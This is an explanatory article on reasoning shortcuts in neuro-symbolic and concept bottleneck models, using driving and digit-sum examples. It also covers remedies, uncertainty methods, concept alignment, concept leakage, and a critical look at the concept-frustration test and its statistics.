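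Labelling the pedestrians cuts the 27 possible assignments to 4. The network must now report a pedestrian exactly when there is one, so when there is only a red light, it must report only a red light. When there is a pedestrian, the car stops whether or not the network also reports a red light. Each of the two situations with a pedestrian therefore has two possible reports, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 assignments.

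If each concept variable depends only on its own object, the variables can take on only their intended meanings, even without labels. When there is a pedestrian and no red light, the red-light variable must have the same value as on an empty road, which is "absent", so only the pedestrian variable can make the car stop. By the same reasoning, only the red-light variable can make the car stop when there is a red light and no pedestrian. But this works only if the training setup specifies which object belongs to which variable. If it requires only that each variable depend on one object, the network can still swap the two meanings completely. With dashcam pictures, this method requires either boxes drawn around the objects, which few datasets have, or an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

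### When the rule changes

A shortcut does no harm as long as only the answers matter and the rule stays the same. Marconato and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with the example of moving the network to an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Suppose the network has swapped the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian". If a pedestrian steps out while the light is green, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on.

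A less dangerous shortcut is to report a pedestrian whenever the car should stop, which would only keep the ambulance waiting at red lights. Of the 27 assignments, 15 would make the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian. Another 8 would never do that but would stop it needlessly at a red light. The other 4 are the same ones that remain possible when pedestrians are labelled, because the emergency rule depends only on pedestrians. Training on both rules would therefore have the same effect as labelling the pedestrians, provided the model recognises emergencies correctly.

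Shortcuts also undermine explanations and formal verification, even when no new rule is involved. A model may stop for a pedestrian but output "red light" as the reason. Similarly, a formal proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true applies to whatever that variable detects, which may not be pedestrians.

### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the situations in the training data, the training objective, and the range of functions the network can learn. The rule determines how many combinations of concepts share an answer. If the answer were twice one concept plus the other, each of the four combinations would have a different answer (0, 1, 2 or 3), so there would be no shortcuts.

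A small version of the digit-addition task shows how the other causes work. The training data contain only two sums: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The network reads each picture separately. It can read the 4 as any digit if its readings of the 4 and the 5 add up to 9, which allows ten pairs of readings. The 3 and the 2 allow six pairs, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits fit the data. The table shows how many remain after various changes.

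| Change to the training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| The network must also say whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| The network must also give the product | 4 |
| The network must give the sum, the product and the comparison | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

With these two examples, the network can still swap 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, without changing the sum or the product, although according to the survey, sums and products together leave only the intended reading. Adding the comparison settles the order. With the extra sums instead, 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5, which fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.

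The full addition task contains such a double for every digit, so it has no shortcuts for a network that reads each picture separately. This helps explain why DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums alone. A network that read both pictures together could still swap the two digits in every sum.

### What the theory guarantees

If several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, and the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment, even unlimited data cannot identify the right concepts. Choosing another neuro-symbolic architecture does not help either. The systems in the survey combine uncertain concepts in different ways, but they all apply the same rule once the concepts are certain, so they share the shortcuts of the kind counted above.

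If the count is zero, any model that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts, provided two conditions hold. First, the true concepts can be read from the input and determine the answer. Second, mixing two combinations of concepts that lead to different answers makes the system less confident in its best answer. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet the second condition, but not every version of fuzzy logic does.

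Two other results in the survey concern the size of the errors. Yang and colleagues measure how informative a rule is by the average number of combinations that an answer rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" only one, so the average is 2 if both answers are equally common. The maximum is 3. Whenever the average is below the maximum, some network gets every answer right while its error on the concepts is unlimited. (The error can grow without limit because the measure penalises confident mistakes ever more heavily.)

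Wang and colleagues studied inputs with *k* parts, such as *k* digits, that the same recogniser reads one at a time. Their condition is that *k* copies of one value must never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. Addition meets it, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. A rule that asks only whether two binary digits differ does not, since two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. When the condition holds, errors on the concepts shrink along with errors on the answers:

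$$\text{concept error} \leq O\big(\text{answer error}^{1/k}\big)$$

For two digits, the guaranteed limit on concept error is proportional to the square root of the answer error, so a hundredfold cut in answer error, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, lowers the limit only tenfold.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Training penalises wrong concepts directly | Ruling out every shortcut may take labels for every combination |
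| Prototypes | A few labelled examples anchor each concept | Examples of a concept must lie close together in the embedding space |
| Extra constraints | The rule states, for example, that a light is never both red and green | Needs expertise, and some rules leave nothing to add |
| Several tasks | The same concepts must satisfy several rules | Needs answers for every task, and useful tasks are hard to find |
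| Separate processing | Each concept depends on one object | Someone or something must locate the objects |
| Reconstruction | The concepts must contain enough information to redraw the input | Needs another network and is impractical for street scenes |
| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of a picture must get the same concepts, and other pictures different ones | No guarantee, and an alteration can change what a picture shows |
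| Abduction | The system infers concepts that would explain the answer and trains on them | It may infer the wrong ones |
| Entropy maximisation | Training spreads predictions over all the concepts | No guarantee that the concepts are right |
| Smoothing | Training discourages confident predictions | Mixtures of shortcuts survive |

Marconato and colleagues report only whether each remedy prevented every shortcut in a given test. Concept labels and prototypes did so on digit sums and on pictures of simple shapes. On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam pictures, researchers have tried concept labels, prototypes, abduction and entropy maximisation, and none prevented every shortcut. Several other remedies have no results for that dataset. The evidence that remedies can remove shortcuts is therefore strongest in the tasks where the concepts are easiest to tell apart.

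Combining remedies can backfire, since smoothing keeps concepts uncertain while concept labels and reconstruction push the network to commit itself.

Renaming the concepts after training works only if the network has simply swapped their names. That is true of just one of the 26 driving shortcuts. The other 25 mix pedestrians and red lights in ways that renaming cannot undo.

Engineers cannot detect shortcuts by checking a model's answers, but they can estimate how many are possible before training. A tool called countrss does this by turning the possible assignments into a logical formula and approximately counting its solutions. After training, engineers can compare the model's concepts with labels, if they have any, or train more models and check whether their concepts agree.

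Concept bottleneck models can also go wrong because they usually learn the final rule as well as the concepts. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two numbers is odd, and the training data never pair an even first number with an odd second one. If odd counts as 1 and even as 0, a model that subtracts the second value from the first gets the correct answers, 0, 0 and 1, for the pairs it has seen, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing pair. Labelling the concepts would not have prevented this error, because only the rule is wrong. Language models can fail in a similar way when they write their own concepts and programs. The survey cites work by Stein and colleagues in which such models produced poorly grounded symbols but still reached high accuracy.

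### Making a model's doubt visible

If a shortcut cannot be removed, the model could at least assign low confidence to the affected concepts. Neuro-symbolic models tend to assign them high confidence instead, because training does not penalize wrong concepts that still produce correct answers.

Many of these models cannot represent the right kind of uncertainty anyway, because they treat their concepts as independent of one another. Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian and no red light, and the network is equally uncertain between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light". An independent model has to give each concept a probability of 50 percent. It then gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent, which means a 25 percent chance that the car should go. But the car should certainly stop, because both possibilities require it. The model cannot express its uncertainty about the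 concepts and also be certain of this answer.

A method called bears solves this by training several networks that all get the answers right, with a penalty that pushes them towards different concepts. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their concept predictions then gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights, though every network still outputs "stop". If the networks all label green lights the same way, confidence for green lights stays high. In experiments, models' confidence was a better guide to which concepts were affected by shortcuts when using bears than when using other ways of estimating uncertainty, and 5 to 10 networks were enough.

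NeSyDM needs only one network. It starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so the value it gives one concept can depend on those already filled in. It did at least as well as BEARS at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

Neither method removes a shortcut, but both can reduce labelling work by showing which concepts people should label first. Agreement among several networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

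### Alignment as the transfer of names

Counting shortcuts requires a list of the true concepts and the assumption that everyone means the same thing by them. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define alignment relative to a particular person. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient.

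In one thought experiment, a person has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the model's internal values. Turning the "colour" knob changes only the colour of the object in the picture. If the person can see which of the model's values responds and how, they can name that value "colour". The definition is causal because it depends on changing one thing at a time, as in testing the wolf classifier on a wolf without snow.

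In the simplest case, where the person's concepts can vary independently, each of the model's values *M<sub>j</sub>* must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

Here *G*<sub>π(j)</sub> is the one concept that controls the value, *N<sub>j</sub>* is random noise, and μ<sub>j</sub> is the function that connects them. This function must rise or fall steadily, on average, as the concept increases. Suppose objects come in sizes 1 to 4. A model that represents them as 10, 20, 30 and 40, or as 40, 30, 20 and 10, is aligned. If a model uses 20, 40, 10 and 30, its value still depends only on size and distinguishes all four sizes, but someone who has seen the values for sizes 1 and 2 would wrongly expect an even higher one for size 3. The value is disentangled, meaning that it responds to only one concept, but it is not aligned.

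By this definition, the network that swapped pedestrians and red lights is aligned. Each of its variables responds to one thing, and a person turning the knobs would soon name them correctly. The harm comes from the names the programmer gave them in advance. A network that reports a pedestrian for either a pedestrian or a red light is not aligned, because its "pedestrian" variable responds to two knobs and no single name fits.

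A change in one concept often changes others. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who knows this expects the model's value for colour to change along with its value for temperature. Marconato and colleagues point out that alignment can hold when the metal itself is heated but fail when someone edits the temperature value inside the model. If the model has no internal link from temperature to colour, raising its temperature value does not change its colour value. Correcting one concept in a concept bottleneck model therefore does not update the concepts that depend on it unless the model contains those links.

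Marconato and colleagues consider perfect alignment neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for communication. People can misread a well-aligned explanation because they are distracted or overloaded, and they often understand each other without agreeing on the exact meaning of every word. A model that classifies apples needs to be aligned only on the concepts its explanations mention.

### Concept leakage

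A model may also label a concept correctly in every case but encode other information in the concept's value, which is called concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail", which nearly all cats and dogs have. It might give "fur" a value of 0.9 for dogs and 0.8 for cats. Both values correctly mark fur as present, but the last step of the model can identify the species from the difference. Leakage works like an undeclared side channel, so a test that switches off the declared side channel would miss it.

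Leakage can occur even when people have labelled every concept. In an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network learned shape and size from labelled pictures of a small white figure in the centre. The researchers then froze the network and moved the figure towards the edges. A classifier that received only the "shape" and "size" values predicted better than chance whether the figure was closer to the top right or the bottom left corner.

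They measure leakage by how much the concepts improve the best possible prediction of something they should know nothing about:

$$\Lambda = \max \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid \text{concepts})] - \max \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)]$$

The first term is the average log-probability that the best predictor with access to the concepts gives to the true answer *Y*. The second is the same average for the best predictor without them. If both corners are equally likely, the best predictor without the concepts gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Suppose the best predictor with the concepts always gives one corner a probability of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time. It scores 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72 bits, so the leakage is about 0.28 bits. The maximum leakage is 1 bit, which occurs when the corner can be predicted with certainty from the concepts.

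Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts don't leak. They also argue that zero leakage means the concepts contain none of the information they should exclude, here the figure's position, but this step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. If "size" also recorded how far the figure was from the centre, it would contain information about position without helping to predict which corner the figure was in. A test with one question can therefore detect a leak but not rule one out.

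Leakage may also explain why one of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models gave slightly worse answers when it was supplied with the true concept values. This would happen if the final step relied on information hidden in the predicted values, because replacing those values removes that information.

### When the human list is incomplete

All these tests assume that the human concepts are the right standard. The test for concept frustration by Parisini and colleagues checks the human list itself. With *Z*₁₂ for the similarity between two known concepts, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the similarity of each to an unlabelled feature, the three are frustrated if

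$$\text{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

The two known concepts should resemble each other if both resemble the hidden feature or both oppose it, and should be opposed if one resembles it and the other opposes it. The idea comes from physics, where three magnets are called frustrated if no arrangement satisfies all three forces between them.

The test depends on how one measures similarity. Parisini and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the same task and count a direction in the embedding space only as far as it changes that classifier's answer:

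$$s(u,v) = \frac{u^\top F v}{\sqrt{u^\top F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

The matrix *F* records which directions affect the answer, averaged over inputs for which the classifier's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), and only the first number affects the answer. Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, but their task-based similarity is 1, so they are the same concept for this task.

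In the flat-world simulations, the known concepts were the distances to the two poles, and the missing concept was depth, which shortens both distances on a round Earth. The models had to determine from a noisy signal whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. Across 50 simulations of each world, the average frustration score was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one (p = 0.0054). With ordinary distance, the scores were 0.045 and 0.049, not a significant difference (p = 0.118).

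This is weaker support than it appears. The flat Earth, where depth should not frustrate anything, still scored 0.126, so a score means little without a comparison. The researchers also chose the range from 0.2 to 0.8 because it gave the clearest difference, although the other ranges they tried gave a difference in the same direction. The simulated round Earth does not quite have the pattern they describe, either. Among points at the same depth, the distance to one pole rises as the distance to the other falls. But over all points, at the depths the researchers used, the two distances have a slightly positive correlation of about 0.14, which is consistent with depth shortening both.

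A larger simulation used 600 artificial datasets in which the researchers controlled how hidden concepts related to known ones. The table gives averages.

| Relation of hidden to known concepts | Bottleneck accuracy (%) | Ordinary classifier (%) | Task-based frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.3 | 93.5 | 0.016 |
| Consistent | 71.8 | 93.6 | 0.028 |
| Frustrated | 69.9 | 93.6 | 0.037 |

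Frustration made the bottleneck model worse but not the ordinary classifier, so the task had not become harder. But most of the drop from 78.3 percent also occurred when the hidden concepts were consistent with the known ones. The frustration scores are also hard to interpret. In these datasets the answer depends on a weighted sum of the concepts, so for an ideal classifier the same single direction would matter for every input. Every task-based similarity would then be 1 or −1, and no three concepts could be frustrated. The small positive scores must therefore arise because the trained classifiers were not ideal.

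Parisini and colleagues then ran two tests on real data. In each, they compared a bottleneck model that had only two known concepts with one that also had a third, missing from the first. In the language test, models had to recognise sarcastic headlines among 28,000. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. In the vision test, models had to tell gulls from terns in 887 pictures. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern.

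| Measure | Headlines, two concepts | Headlines, three | Birds, two concepts | Birds, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based frustration of the two known concepts | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy (%) | 72.8 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for both), while the version based on ordinary distance showed no significant change. The accuracy gains were not significant (p = 0.058 for headlines and 0.097 for birds). Each comparison rests on ten rounds of training with overlapping data, so even the significant results are fragile.

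The researchers had also picked three concepts they already knew were frustrating. They showed that supplying the missing concept lowers the score, but not that a high score would have led anyone to find it. They did not add an equally informative third concept that was consistent with the other two, which would have shown whether the score responds to the contradiction or just to a longer list. Even a reliable score would only point to an unnamed direction in the embedding space, and someone would still have to work out that it stood for depth, intensity or a wing pattern.
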